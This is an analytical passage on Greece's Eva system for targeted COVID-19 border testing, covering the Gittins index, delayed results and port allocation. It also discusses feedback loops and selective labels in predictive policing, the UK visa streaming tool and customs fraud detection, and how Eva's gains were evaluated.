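In this formula *r* is the overall rate and *v* is the variance of the true rates between types, which the program estimated after allowing for chance. A strength of 300 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.6 in 1,000 in the true rates. If the standard deviation were only 1 in 1,000, the strength would be nearly 2,000, and the program would give much less weight to any one country's results. That seems right, because when countries are similar, an unusual result from one is more likely to be luck.

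The program made these calculations separately for white-listed, grey-listed and black-listed countries, so the estimate for a grey-listed country with few travellers drew on results from other grey-listed countries. This method reduces error on average, but estimates for travellers from rarely seen countries depended mostly on the results of travellers from other countries. In the example, 86% of the first group's estimate comes from the overall rate.

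### Adding the value of learning

The program ranked the types by a single score that reflected both the estimate and the uncertainty. The score was a version of the Gittins index, a tool for bandit problems. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) explains the idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. A gambler who finds an unfamiliar slot machine can try it and walk away if it pays badly, so the machine is worth more than its expected payout. The index is the guaranteed payout that the gambler would value as much as the chance to try the machine.

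Computing the exact index takes a lot of work, because the gambler might learn something from every future play. Gutin and Farias, in *Optimistic Gittins Indices*, proposed a shortcut. They assume that after a fixed number of plays the gambler finds out the machine's true payout rate. Real learning is slower than that, so the shortcut never gives a lower score than the exact index, which is why they call it optimistic. With one play, the formula is:

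*G* = *m* + γ × E[max(*G* − *R*, 0)]

*G* is the index, *m* is the estimated prevalence and *R* is the unknown true prevalence. γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future finds count. The expression after γ is the average amount by which *R* could fall short of *G*. The decision-maker avoids that loss by switching to the guaranteed option once *R* is revealed, so this part of the formula is the value of learning.

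Suppose a type's true prevalence is equally likely to be 0 or 8 in 1,000, so the estimate is 4. With γ at 0.9, the formula is *G* = 4 + 0.9 × 0.5 × *G*, so the index is about 7.3. A type with a known prevalence of 5 in 1,000 has an index of 5, because there is nothing left to learn about it. The program would therefore test the uncertain type first, even though its estimate is lower. With γ at 0.5, the uncertain type's index falls to 5.3, still above 5. With γ at 0, its index is just the estimate, 4, and the program would test the known type first.

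Eva's designers looked only one step ahead because their data went out of date quickly. Information about a country's travellers in mid-August would be useless by mid-September, so there was little point in calculating its long-term value.

With γ set to 0.5, the index is about 5.6 in 1,000 for the first group in the table and 4.1 for the second. Learning adds 1.0 to the index of the group with 50 tests and only 0.3 to that of the group with 3,000.

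The designers also worried that the program's estimates would be overconfident, because prevalence might have jumped since the last results or the model might be wrong in some other way. So each night, before ranking the types, the program counted its evidence on each type as only 10% to 50% of the actual amount. This widened the uncertainty around the estimates without changing them, which raised the value of testing a type to learn more about it.

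The designers adjusted the percentage from time to time so that every type with enough arrivals got at least 500 tests every 14 days. Bastani and colleagues say that this is roughly enough to tell a prevalence of 0.5% from one of 0.1% with high probability. That seems optimistic, because 500 tests at 0.5% find 2.5 infections on average but none about 8% of the time, and at 0.1% they find at least one about 39% of the time. The minimum was enough to reveal a country where infections had soared, but it would often have missed a moderate rise.

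The designers estimated the share of tests used for exploration by counting those that a purely exploitative program would have given to someone else. The share jumped in mid-August, when Greece grey-listed several countries on the same day and Eva needed new risk estimates for their travellers. It then settled at roughly 40%. By Eva's estimates, average prevalence among the people it tested was only about 20% lower than it would have been under pure exploitation, so most of the exploration tests must have gone to types with moderate risk.

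### Counting tests still in the laboratory

In a textbook bandit problem, the gambler sees the result of each play before choosing the next. Eva allocated thousands of tests at once, and the results took up to two days to arrive, so about 10,000 results could be outstanding at any time.

The simple version of the method fails when results are delayed. The program gives a test to the type of traveller with the highest index. No result comes back, so the index stays the same and the next test goes to the same type. This continues until the program runs out of travellers of that type, long after it has allocated enough tests to learn what it needs about them. The next night, the results are still in the laboratory, so it does the same again.

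The designers dealt with this by having the program update its record with the expected result, which they call a certainty-equivalent update. If a type's estimate is 0.0046, each test adds 0.0046 of a positive and 0.9954 of a negative to the program's working record. Before it began the new list, the program made one such update for each test still in the laboratory. It then made another each time it allocated a test.

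Suppose 100 tests from the first group are still in the laboratory. With the imaginary tests included, the group's record goes from 1.6 positives in 350 tests to about 2.06 in 450. The estimate stays at 0.0046, but the standard deviation falls from 3.6 to 3.2 in 1,000, and the index falls from about 5.6 to 5.5.

These small changes add up. For example, a third group with a well-established prevalence of 5.3 in 1,000 would start the night ranked below the first group. After a little over 300 pending tests in the first group, the third group would move ahead, and the program would start testing its travellers instead. Without the updates, the program would test everyone in the first group before testing anyone from the third.

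Bastani and colleagues calculated the test allocation for 1 September 2020 both ways, using Eva's real data on arrivals and test results. They show ten countries, identified by letters, for which the two plans differed. Types A and J show the clearest contrast.

| | Type A | Type J |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated prevalence, per 1,000 | 2.89 | 0.54 |
| Share of arrivals tested without the updates | About 30% | Over 50% |
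| Share of arrivals tested with the updates | Nearly 100% | Very small |

Without the updates, the program gave a higher share of tests to type J travellers than to type A travellers, although type J's estimated risk was less than a fifth of type A's. At the estimated rates, 100 tests would find an average of 0.05 infections among type J travellers and 0.29 among type A.

The comparison covers a single day and ten countries where the plans disagreed, so it does not show how large the benefit was over the season. It also uses Eva's estimates of prevalence instead of the true values. But the fault it illustrates would affect any system that allocates many checks before seeing results. A customs service that chooses each morning which containers to inspect that day could have the same problem.

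The updates count a test as information as soon as the program allocates it. If the household never travels, no result arrives, and the program's estimate for that type has presumably been slightly overconfident for a day or two.

### Saving tests at small ports

The index determined which type of traveler to test next, but the program also had to decide where to test them. If it assigned Germans the tests at the few ports North Macedonians used early in the night, no tests would be left at those ports when the North Macedonian type reached the top of the ranking.

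Once the program had chosen a type of traveller, it took tests from the port with the most left, among those where travellers of that type were due. Suppose port X has 200 tests and port Y has 10, Germans are arriving at both, and North Macedonians are arriving only at Y. When Germans are the chosen type, the program uses 190 tests at X, bringing it down to 10, before it uses any at Y. If it alternated between the two ports, Y would run out after about 20 tests in total, leaving none for the North Macedonians.

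The rule does not guarantee the best plan. Finding the best plan would have meant solving a huge optimisation problem with a yes-or-no decision for every traveller, and the program had only minutes. The program also could not move tests from one port to another. On one day that the designers charted, the type of traveller with the lowest estimated risk still received many tests, because those travellers were landing at a port with unusually high testing capacity.

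The designers also wanted each group's samples to come from more than one port and go to more than one laboratory, because a single breakdown could otherwise have left them with no information about that group.

Once the program had set the number of tests for each type at each port, it picked individual travellers at random. Two people of the same type who arrived at the same port on the same day therefore had the same chance of selection. Border agents could also test people on their own initiative, but they did so for only 0.6% of arrivals.

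### From the swab to the next list

Nurses took a sample from each selected traveller, who then had to isolate. According to INFORMS, couriers collected samples from the ports twice a day. The designers planned for each laboratory to use no more than 80% of its capacity. Without spare capacity, any problem would have caused a backlog, and late results would have meant that Eva's selections were based on old information.

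Laboratories mixed samples in groups of five and tested each mixture. A negative result cleared all five people. If the result is positive, the usual procedure is to test the five separately. At a prevalence of 2 in 1,000, only about 1% of mixtures contain an infection, so 100 people need about 21 tests instead of 100. Greece's expert committee rejected larger groups and rapid tests because of doubts about their accuracy.

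People who tested positive went into quarantine while contact tracers started work, and everyone else could continue their trip. The results went into Eva's database without names.

A test result took at least three days from the swab to affect who got tested. If a nurse swabbed a passenger on Saturday 22 August, the laboratory had until Monday to report, and the result first counted in the run for Tuesday 25 August. It kept counting through 7 September. Each night the program moved the 14-day window forward by a day, recalculated the overall rates and the estimates, and built a new list.

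Eva therefore responded quickly by the standards of public health statistics, but not immediately. If infections surged in a country on a Saturday, travellers from there were no more likely to be selected for testing until at least Tuesday.

### Safety, accuracy and officials' trust

The designers made some choices because they had to persuade ministers and epidemiologists to rely on a new system during an emergency. They made others to keep dangerous groups from going unnoticed or to improve the estimates.

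| Choice | What it mainly served |
|---|---|
| Exploration, with at least 500 tests per type every 14 days | Safety |
| Saving tests at small ports | Safety |
| Splitting off risky regions | Accuracy |
| 14-day window and weighted estimates | Accuracy |
| Updates for tests still in the laboratory | Accuracy in targeting, and trust |
| Few types, all based on origin | Trust, and accuracy when data were scarce |
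| An index that gives the same score every time | Trust |

The designers had the most trouble convincing people of the need for exploration. Some of the officials and experts working with them at first thought it wasteful to test travellers from countries with modest estimates. The designers added a chart to officials' dashboards showing each type's estimate with a bar for the range of plausible values. A long bar meant that a country that looked safe might not be, and that a few more tests would settle the question. A second chart showed how many arrivals of each type Eva was testing and how many it was letting through.

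The updates for pending tests also helped here. Officials who had accepted a few tests of travellers from a country whose risk was uncertain would have had good reason to object if Eva had tested over half the travellers from one of the safest countries.

Trust also influenced the choice of the Gittins index, which always gives the same ranking for the same data. A popular alternative, Thompson sampling, draws a plausible prevalence at random for each type and tests the type with the highest draw. It explores well, but two runs on the same data can produce different lists, so officials who asked why one country ranked above another would have to be told that it was partly chance.

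The designers decided against a more complex model for the estimates because its results could change drastically after one new case. They concede that their method was "not the most sophisticated statistical machinery", but doctors and epidemiologists could understand it. Every type was a country or a region, so health officials could also compare Eva's estimates with what they knew from other sources. This would have been much harder with a type such as "men in their thirties from these eleven regions".

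## Errors that come from learning only about people who are checked

An authority that checks only some travellers learns the truth only about those it checks. Statisticians call this selective labels, because only some cases get a label, meaning a recorded result such as a positive or negative test. Refugee placement has a similar gap, because nobody learns how a family would have done in a different town.

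Missing labels become a problem when earlier results determine who gets checked next. If officials picked people at random, the missing labels would do little harm, because the people they checked would resemble the people they didn't.

### How a chance result becomes permanent

Suppose two groups of travellers both have a true infection prevalence of 2 in 1,000. A border post has tested 1,000 people from each and found 3 infections in the first group and 1 in the second. With samples of this size, two groups with the same prevalence produce different counts about 79% of the time. From now on, the post gives every test to the group with the higher estimate.

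| Per 1,000 | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 2 | 2 |
| Estimate after 1,000 tests each | 3 | 1 |
| Typical estimate after 10,000 more tests | 2.1 | 1 |

All 10,000 extra tests go to the first group and find about 20 infections, so its estimate falls to 23 in 11,000, or about 2.1 per 1,000, and keeps moving towards 2. This is still above the second group's estimate of 1 per 1,000, so the post has no reason to test the second group again. It would do so only if a long run of negative results brought the first group's estimate below 1 per 1,000, and the chance of that ever happening is about 4%.

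The post corrected the estimate that was too high because it kept testing those people, but it did too little testing to correct the one that was too low. The errors that last in such a system are therefore mostly underestimates about people on whom it has little data. An auditor who compared the post's predictions with its recent test results would still find the predictions accurate.

The number of infections found would not reveal the problem either, since testing either group finds an average of 2 infections per 1,000 tests. But the first group bears the whole burden of testing, and officials who read the estimates would think its members were twice as risky as the others. If prevalence in the second group later rose to 10 in 1,000, the post would find only a fifth of the infections it could, and its records would not show this. Eva's exploration tests were a safeguard against this problem.

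### Patrols that follow their own records

The post in this example at least divides infections by tests. A system that counts detections without adjusting for search effort can make worse errors. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed this problem in software that uses past crime records to decide where police should patrol.

In their model, one officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour.

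When the two areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With 3 red and 1 black, area A ends up with more than half the patrols 87.5% of the time. Further patrols do not move the share towards the correct 50%.

The result is more extreme when two areas have different crime rates. If a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in area A and 11% of the time in area B, the officer eventually goes only to B, with probability 1. Ensign and colleagues wanted patrols in proportion to crime, which would send about 52% of them to B.

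Whether sending every patrol to B is a mistake depends on the objective. If conditions never changed, an authority that wanted only the most detections would send every patrol there, and the objection would be unequal treatment. But whatever the objective, the urn should not be read as a measure of crime, because nearly all the balls end up black even though the two areas are almost the same.

The proposed correction is to discard some records, and to discard more from the places where officers go most. Suppose patrols find a crime on 10% of visits in both areas, and the officer spends 900 days out of 1,000 in A. The records will show 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Discarding 90% of the first and 10% of the second leaves 9 from each. In general, if *p* is the share of patrols that go to A, and λ is the chance of finding a crime on a visit:

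chance of adding a record for A = *p* × λ(A) × (1 − *p*)

chance of adding a record for B = (1 − *p*) × λ(B) × *p*

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is the same in both lines, so the new records are in proportion to the true crime rates. Inverse propensity weighting, which weights each record by one divided by its chance of selection, makes the same correction without discarding data. Neither method works if *p* is 0 or 1. The second group of travellers above had no chance of being tested, so there were no new results to reweight.

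Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on data from Oakland, California. One area had 609 past drug incidents on record and another had 7, but estimates based on health surveys put daily drug use at 3.69 incidents in the first and 2.36 in the second. If patrols had matched drug use, the first area would have received 61% of them. The uncorrected urn model sent every patrol there, while the corrected one settled near 61%. Adding crimes that residents reported made the uncorrected result less extreme but still wrong. The researchers also simulated PredPol, a commercial program, retraining it each day on the previous 180 days of incidents. Its patrol shares varied wildly from one simulated year to the next. With the correction, they still varied a lot, but around the right value.

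All of this assumes that an officer who visits an area finds crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues warn that without this assumption the loop remains and the correction may fail. The assumption is reasonable for a laboratory test but much weaker for an immigration officer's judgement that someone's story is implausible.

### Always picking the highest score

Most risk tools score individuals on several features, which can cause another kind of error. In *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) studied insurers that investigate only the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud. They simulated claims with two equally important features, each scored from 0 to 1. Their model initially gave the first feature twice as much weight as the second, and they updated the weights after each of 1,000 investigations.

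The model that always chose the highest-scoring claim ended up with the wrong weights in all 50 runs. It investigated only claims with both features at their maximum, so it learned how risky the combination was but not how much each feature contributed. A border authority would have the same problem if it searched only travellers who had both paid in cash and booked at the last minute. It could learn that the two together predicted smuggling and still badly misjudge someone who had only booked late.

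Revelas and colleagues propose making each claim's chance of investigation proportional to its predicted risk. If three travellers have predicted risks of 6, 3 and 1 in 1,000 and officers can check one of them, their chances of being checked are 60%, 30% and 10%. In the same simulation, the model recovered the correct weights under this rule. They also proved that the standard formula for updating the model stays valid under selection, as long as selection depends only on past data, so the errors come from too little variety in the cases checked. They have a conjecture about how much variety is enough but have not proved it.

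They also compared their rule with Thompson sampling, the partly random method that Eva's designers decided against. Thompson sampling soon learned which claims were most often fraudulent but remained poor at estimating the low-risk ones. The comparison slightly favoured the proposed rule, which started with the correct form of equation for the whole population, while Thompson sampling had to learn about 50 groups separately. Even so, the result matters at a border, where nearly everyone is low-risk, because a method that is good at finding offenders may still be bad at estimating how risky ordinary travellers are.

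### The UK visa streaming tool

A feedback loop can form without a learning algorithm. From 2015 the UK Home Office used a "streaming tool" to sort visa applications into green, amber and red. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, a 2017 report by the UK's independent borders inspector (ICIBI), describes the tool as a series of yes/no questions. Staff revised it using intelligence and feedback from the people deciding applications.

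The streaming tool was a fixed system that people revised periodically. It was not reinforcement learning, because it had no reward to maximise and changed only when somebody edited it. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) likens it to reinforcement learning because its results fed back into its ratings, but people fed those results back.

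The Home Office kept a list of "suspect" nationalities and automatically gave applicants who held one a red rating. According to UK Human Rights Blog, a nationality could get onto the list through a high number of "adverse events", which included refused visa applications as well as overstaying and unauthorised work. A red rating brought closer scrutiny, and an officer who wanted to approve a red application had to justify it to a more senior one.

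Suppose 1,000 people of one nationality apply each year, and the record counts 30 overstays and 50 refusals as 80 adverse events. The nationality goes on the list. The next year officials refuse 200 applicants, and overstays fall to 20. Conduct has improved, but the record now shows 220 adverse events, so the case for keeping the nationality on the list looks far stronger.

In January and February 2017, the Croydon office refused 51% of the 6,421 visit applications with a red rating and under 4% of the 13,560 with a green one. These figures are consistent with a feedback loop but do not prove it, because an accurate tool would also give red ratings to weaker applications. Refusals cannot show which explanation is right, because once officials refuse a visa, nobody learns whether the applicant would have gone home on time. The Home Office instead counted the refusal itself as evidence, although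 the official who refused had already seen the rating. ICIBI warned of confirmation bias and found that managers appeared to use the ratings to defend decisions that inspectors questioned.

The tool did use some outside evidence. Managers told inspectors that it used data on known abuses, such as breaches of visa conditions after arrival. ICIBI's *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* describes enforcement intelligence staff who investigated patterns of abuse and passed on their findings. This evidence could have corrected a mistaken rating, although enforcement teams also choose whom to look for. The Home Office did not reveal how much weight each factor carried, so the size of the loop's effect is unknown.

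The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, challenged the tool in court with the support of Foxglove, a technology-justice group. They argued that the tool discriminated by nationality and that the loop made it irrational. The Home Office denied discrimination but suspended the tool from 7 August 2020. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), a notice from two of the charity's barristers, calls the case the first known successful challenge to an algorithmic decision-making system. The challenge led to the tool's removal but produced no judgment on whether such a loop is unlawful.

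### Customs experiments with random checks

To measure what a selective system misses, an authority would have to check everyone. Customs services in three African countries came close, inspecting nearly 100% of imports. *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) uses their inspection records to simulate a service that inspects far fewer imports. *GraphFC* (2023), another study of customs fraud, describes inspection rates above 90% as rare.

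The records covered 0.42 million imports in country M, 1.93 million in N and 4.17 million in T, over four or five years. The simulation began with a month of full results, then cut inspections week by week to 10% of goods. From then on, a model called DATE picked the most suspicious items, and the researchers retrained it every week using results only for the items it had picked. In a second version, DATE chose 90% of the inspections and the rest were random.

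The table gives the extra duty each approach raised, as a percentage of what a perfect choice of the same number of items would have raised.

| Approach | Country M | Country N | Country T |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inspections random | 7.9 | 10.0 | 11.1 |
| 90% targeted, 10% random | 61.5 | 84.0 | 56.7 |
| All inspections targeted | 59.6 | 83.2 | 15.6 |

In countries M and N, the random inspections made little difference. In country T, the model without them became almost as bad as picking at random, even though its training data grew every week. More sophisticated exploration, which selected uncertain and varied items, raised the figure for T only to about 57.7%, so nearly all the benefit came from exploring at all.

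In the inspection records from country T, the fully targeted model directed about 411,000 inspections at 1,392 importers. With exploration, the same number of inspections reached many thousands more importers and found over twice as many frauds. One importer had made 59 declarations by August 2017, eight of them fraudulent, and neither version had selected any of them for inspection. An exploratory inspection then found a fraud, and the version with exploration went on to detect later and larger ones. The fully targeted model never detected that importer's fraud.

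These were simulations with retrained models, and they dealt with goods rather than people. The importers in the records also knew that customs inspected nearly everything. At a 10% inspection rate, some would surely have cheated more, or differently, so more data of the same kind would not remove this limit.

### Drift and changes of behaviour

Exploration mattered in country T because its trade changed. For one class of goods, two countries supplied most imports in 2015, but from 2017 a third became the main supplier. The data from before the change gave a model no examples of the new pattern.

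*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a survey of ways to spot such changes, separates abrupt drift from gradual, incremental and recurring drift. It also distinguishes virtual drift, where the mix of cases changes (as when more families arrive during school holidays), from real drift, where the same kind of case becomes more or less risky (as when infections surge in a city whose travellers look just as they did last week).

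The detectors in that survey mostly monitor a model's performance, which a border authority can measure only on the people it checks. If infections surged in a group that nobody tested, the model's measured error rate would stay the same.

*Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) used a measure that needs no inspection results. It compares incoming declarations with those of the previous four weeks and gives a score from 0 (no change) to 1. The score was about 0.15 in country M and 0.3 in country T. In a fourth country, C, it jumped from about 0.05 to 0.2 in 2018, around the time exploration began to help there. The measure can detect unfamiliar importers and goods, but not a familiar importer who starts to cheat while filling in the same kind of declaration.

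Mai and colleagues also tested exploration shares from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points. The best share was 20% in country C, 10% in T and zero in M and N. Kim and colleagues had found a small benefit from 10% random inspections in M and N, perhaps because they used a different prediction model and, in M, simulated inspecting 10% of goods rather than 2%.

An authority cannot know the best share in advance, so the researchers built a method called ADAPT that adjusts it using the drift score and recent results. Over the whole period in country T, ADAPT raised 43.9% of the possible revenue, against 14.1% with no exploration. On goods from new importers, it raised 13.2%, against 1.1%. In country M, where there was little drift for exploration to guard against, ADAPT raised less than pure targeting, 56.2% against 61.9%.

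Some drift occurs because people adapt to the checks. Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021), drawing on experience at Booking.com in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, call drift adversarial when fraudsters adapt to detection and natural when ordinary customers change their habits. *Adapting to Concept Drift in Credit Card Transaction Data Streams* tested a contextual bandit against simulated fraudsters who altered their behaviour to avoid detection. It reports that the bandit earned more reward than models that did not learn while in use, particularly when behaviour drifted.

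Travellers can also avoid checks. A smuggler can switch ports, and an honest tourist who fears losing two days of a holiday to isolation can enter through a country with fewer tests. Suppose a port's detections fall from 10 to 5 per 1,000 checks after it starts targeting a certain route. The checks may have deterred people, or the same people may now be using another route. Results from the targeted route alone cannot show which happened, but random checks elsewhere could.

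Discarding old results is a common remedy for drift, but its effect on a feedback loop depends on how the system treats missing data. Under Eva's method, a group with no recent tests would return to the overall average, so an old underestimate would not last. In the Oakland simulation, each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, and all the patrols still went to one area. The neglected area also lost its old records and had few new ones to replace them.

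### Who bears the burden of exploration

Most people an authority checks in order to learn will have done nothing wrong. In country T, about 94% of the goods that customs would have inspected for exploration were legitimate. These checks mainly benefit the public and later travellers, while the person being checked loses time.

The selection method affects how widely the burden of testing is spread. Random selection tests groups in proportion to their size, while a rule that prioritises uncertainty tests small groups at the highest rate because they have the fewest past results. Suppose an authority wants 500 tests a fortnight from every country, the minimum that Eva's designers used for types with enough arrivals. Each traveller would have a 1% chance of being tested if their country sent 50,000 people that fortnight and an 83% chance if it sent 600, even without evidence that people from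 the smaller group were more likely to be infected. Combining small countries into one group would reduce this burden but could hide an outbreak in one of them. Exempting people whom officials had checked recently would at least protect frequent travellers from repeated tests.

Medical researchers normally ask for consent, but consent means little at a border if travellers who refuse a check cannot travel. Voluntary exploration would also bring back the problem of selective labels, because people who suspect they are infected, or know they are carrying something prohibited, have the most reason to refuse. An authority therefore has to defend exploration as a compulsory duty, as it would a random luggage search, which is a strong reason to keep the burden on travellers small.

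Fully random checks are the easiest to defend as equal treatment, because being picked doesn't imply suspicion. Nobody can learn to avoid being picked, either. But random checks waste most of the authority's inspection capacity. In the customs simulations, they raised only around a tenth of the possible revenue.

The evidence that points officials to certain people may be an accident of earlier checks, as it was for the first group of travellers above. Checking people only on such evidence, with no exploration, can therefore seem more respectful than it is. Where patterns change quickly, this approach can also fail at its task, as in country T.

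Capped exploration reserves a fixed share of checks for learning. The cap should depend on how long the authority can tolerate being wrong. If the border post tested 10 people a day from the second group and prevalence in that group jumped to 10 in 1,000, it would have about a 76% chance of finding at least one infection within two weeks. With 30 tests a day, the chance would be over 98%. For a fast-moving infection, the extra 20 swabs a day seem worth it. For a stable kind of customs fraud, the results from countries M and N suggest that a very low cap would do little harm.

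This reasoning works for a swab because it is brief and shows whether the person was infected. Questioning someone for hours or searching their phone is harder to justify, since the intrusion is greater and the outcome often depends on an official's opinion.

Detention and refusal of entry differ from checks because they prevent the behaviour that officials want to learn about. Officials cannot find out whether someone they detain would have attended their immigration hearing, or whether someone they turn away would have left on time. Detaining or refusing people to learn about their group would therefore impose a severe burden and yield almost no information about the risk in question, so no cap could make it acceptable.

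To learn whether its risk ratings are too harsh, an authority would have to release or admit some people it would otherwise have detained or refused, and then record what happened. This kind of exploration benefits the people selected and places any risk on the public. The 2017 changes to the US detention tool roughly halved the share of people released, which also reduced the evidence that could have shown whether detaining the others was necessary.

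## Measuring whether targeting works

An authority can count the infections that its targeted tests found, but not the ones that another selection rule would have found among the same travellers. Greece used Eva to target tests in August, so it could not directly observe how many infections random testing would have found that month. Eva's designers estimated that number from Eva's results using inverse propensity weighting, which weights each result by the inverse of the person's chance of having been selected.

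### Inverse propensity weighting

Suppose 10,000 people arrive at a border and health workers test 1,700 of them. The system rates 1,000 arrivals as high-risk. Health workers test 800 of these and find 8 infections. They also test 900 of the other 9,000 and find 1, so targeting finds 9 infections in all.

Random testing would have given everyone a 17% chance of a test. High-risk travellers had an 80% chance under targeting, so each positive among them counts for 0.17/0.80, or about a fifth of a positive. The others had only a 10% chance, so a positive among them counts for 0.17/0.10, or 1.7. The estimate for random testing is:

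8 × (0.17/0.80) + 1 × (0.17/0.10) = 1.7 + 1.7 = 3.4

On these figures, targeting found 2.6 times as many infections as random testing would have. The general formula adds up the groups:

estimate for another rule = Σ positives found × (chance of a test under the other rule) / (chance under the rule in use)

Half of that 3.4 comes from the one infection found among the 900. If health workers had found 3 infections there, the estimate would be 6.8 against 11, and targeting's advantage would shrink to 1.6 times. If they had found none, it would be 1.7 against 8, or 4.7 times. When the average is 1, chance alone produces no positives about 37% of the time and 3 or more about 8% of the time. One day's comparison is therefore nearly worthless, and even a whole season's can depend on a few infections in groups the system rated as safe.

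Eva's exploration tests improved the estimates and also made the evaluation possible, because they gave every group with enough arrivals some chance of being tested, which the method requires.

The evaluator also has to know each traveller's chance of being tested. Eva picked travellers at random within each type and port, so its designers could calculate these chances from their records. *Exploring Drugs and Vaccines Associated with Altered Risks and Severity of COVID-19*, a medical study that used the same method, had to predict each person's chance of a COVID-19 test with a machine-learning model, and any reason for testing that the model missed would distort the weights. A similar problem arose in Greece when border agents chose travellers themselves, since an agent might have noticed a cough that no form recorded. Bastani and colleagues left those few travellers out of the analysis.

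Greece's records also didn't show which of the people who filled in a form had actually travelled, so Eva's designers estimated arrivals from the share of selected travellers who turned up for their test. The designers discarded the results with the largest 2.5% of weights from both Eva's total and the estimate for the other rule. Statisticians often do this because one positive with a huge weight can dominate an estimate. But the largest weights belong to groups that Eva rarely tested, where random testing would have done comparatively well, so discarding them probably made Eva look a little better than it was.

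### Eva's results

Bastani and colleagues compared Eva with random testing and with three rules that test travellers in proportion to a published figure for their country. Each rule had the same number of tests as Eva. The table shows how many infections each would have found, as a percentage of the number Eva found, with the standard error in brackets.

| Rule | August and September | October |
|---|---|---|
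| Random testing | 54.1% (±8.7) | 73.4% (±11.0) |
| Cases per person | 69.0% (±9.4) | 91.5% (±11.7) |
| Deaths per person | 72.7% (±10.6) | 88.8% (±10.5) |
| Share of tests positive | 79.7% (±9.3) | 87.1% (±10.4) |

In the peak season, Eva found about 1.85 times as many infections as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as rules based on public statistics would have. Matching Eva with random testing would have required 85% more tests at every port.

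Eva's peak-season advantage over random testing is between 1.4 and 2.7 times, taking two standard errors either side of the estimate (roughly a 95% interval). In October, it is between just over 1 and about 1.9 times. All three rules based on public statistics do worse than Eva in the peak season, though the range for the rule based on positive tests barely excludes no difference. In October, the ranges for all three include no difference. The designers used pessimistic assumptions to calculate these errors, so the true ranges may be narrower.

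Targeting's advantage over random testing shrank in October largely because tests became less scarce. Greece tested under a fifth of arrivals in the peak season and 31% in October. The results in the example above imply about 10 infected people in each group, or 20 in all. With 3,100 tests instead of 1,700, targeting could cover every high-risk traveller and 2,100 of the others. It would find about 12.3 infections, compared with 6.2 for random testing. The ratio between the two falls from 2.6 to 2.0, and it would be 1 if everyone were tested. Eva's ratio may therefore not apply at a border that can test a different share of travellers.

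The designers did not publish the number of infections behind these percentages, for privacy reasons, but a rough estimate is possible. At 5,400 tests a day and 2 positives per 1,000, Eva would have found about 600 infections in the eight-week peak season, compared with about 330 for random testing. The difference is around 280 people, or five a day for the whole country.

Eva still missed most infected travellers. Randomly testing 18% of arrivals would find about 18% of the infected ones, if infections are spread evenly across the ports. Eva found 1.85 times as many, or about a third of all infected arrivals.

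Some accounts of Eva give a figure higher than the average of 1.85. A Nature editorial, excerpted in The Living Library's *Greece used AI to curb COVID* (2021), reports that Eva found two to four times as many cases as random testing in peak season. The designers' own summary puts "up to" before those numbers, which describe the best stretches of the season, when tests were scarcest. In a separate Nature commentary, which Low (2021) reposts in *Greek AI 2 to 4 Times More Accurate At Asymptomatic Travellers*, Ziad Obermeyer writes that Eva doubled the number of cases found per test, which is closer to the average.

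### Why public statistics did worse

Public statistics describe a country's residents, but a border authority needs to know about the people who travel. Bastani and colleagues found from about 528,000 arrival forms that German visitors to Greece were younger than German adults in general. The statistics were also unreliable. Between mid-April and early July 2020, 51% of daily test counts for the countries that sent travellers to Greece were undefined, and in late May Spain reported a large negative number of deaths for one day to correct its earlier totals.

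The designers then checked whether more sophisticated models could have made better use of the same data. They trained models on two weeks of cases, deaths, tests and positivity rates to predict whether prevalence among a country's travellers was above 0.5%. The scores of 0.50 to 0.62 mentioned earlier are AUROC values, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen high-risk case above a randomly chosen low-risk one. Only the model that could treat each country differently did noticeably better than guessing.

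In Bastani and colleagues' results for the peak season, the rule based on positive tests would have found 47% more infections than random testing (79.7 against 54.1), and the rule based on cases 28% more. Statistics with no predictive value could produce such gains only by luck, so these results are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the public statistics had essentially none.

Part of the explanation may be that the models had to predict Eva's estimates, because nobody knew the true prevalence. If a country's prevalence is 0.5%, 500 tests in a fortnight produce 2 or 3 positives on average, and one more or one fewer could move the country across the threshold. Even perfect predictions of the true prevalence would therefore have failed to match some of the labels. The public figures probably did predict travellers' risk, but only weakly.

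In the companion paper, Bastani and colleagues attribute Eva's advantage over these rules "solely" to learning from recent test results. This seems too strong, because the rules also differed from Eva in other ways. They spread tests in proportion to a single statistic, whereas Eva ranked types by an index and saved tests at small ports. The designers defend proportional testing as better with noisy data, since a country with 101 deaths should not get every test while one with 100 gets none. But a rule that combined all three statistics and used Eva's allocation method would have been a fairer comparison for judging what learning added.

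In other respects the designers' comparison was favourable to the rival rules. The designers applied these rules to statistics that others cleaned up later, which no official had in August 2020, and assumed that each rule came with Eva's own decisions about which countries to grey-list.

### The nine-day lag and early grey-listing

Public statistics also arrive late. To measure the delay, Bastani and colleagues used public case counts from 1 to 20 days later to predict whether each country's prevalence among travellers was above its own median for the summer. If counts from nine days later predicted this best, the public figures were about nine days behind.

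Of the 25 countries that the designers list, 11 had a lag of about nine days, 10 had a lag of one day and 4 had a lag of 16 days, so nine days was only narrowly the most common result. Each country's result also came from only 70 to 90 data points, which is not many for choosing the best of 20 lags. The nine-day figure fits France, where the delay was eight or nine days, but not Britain, which was in the one-day group.

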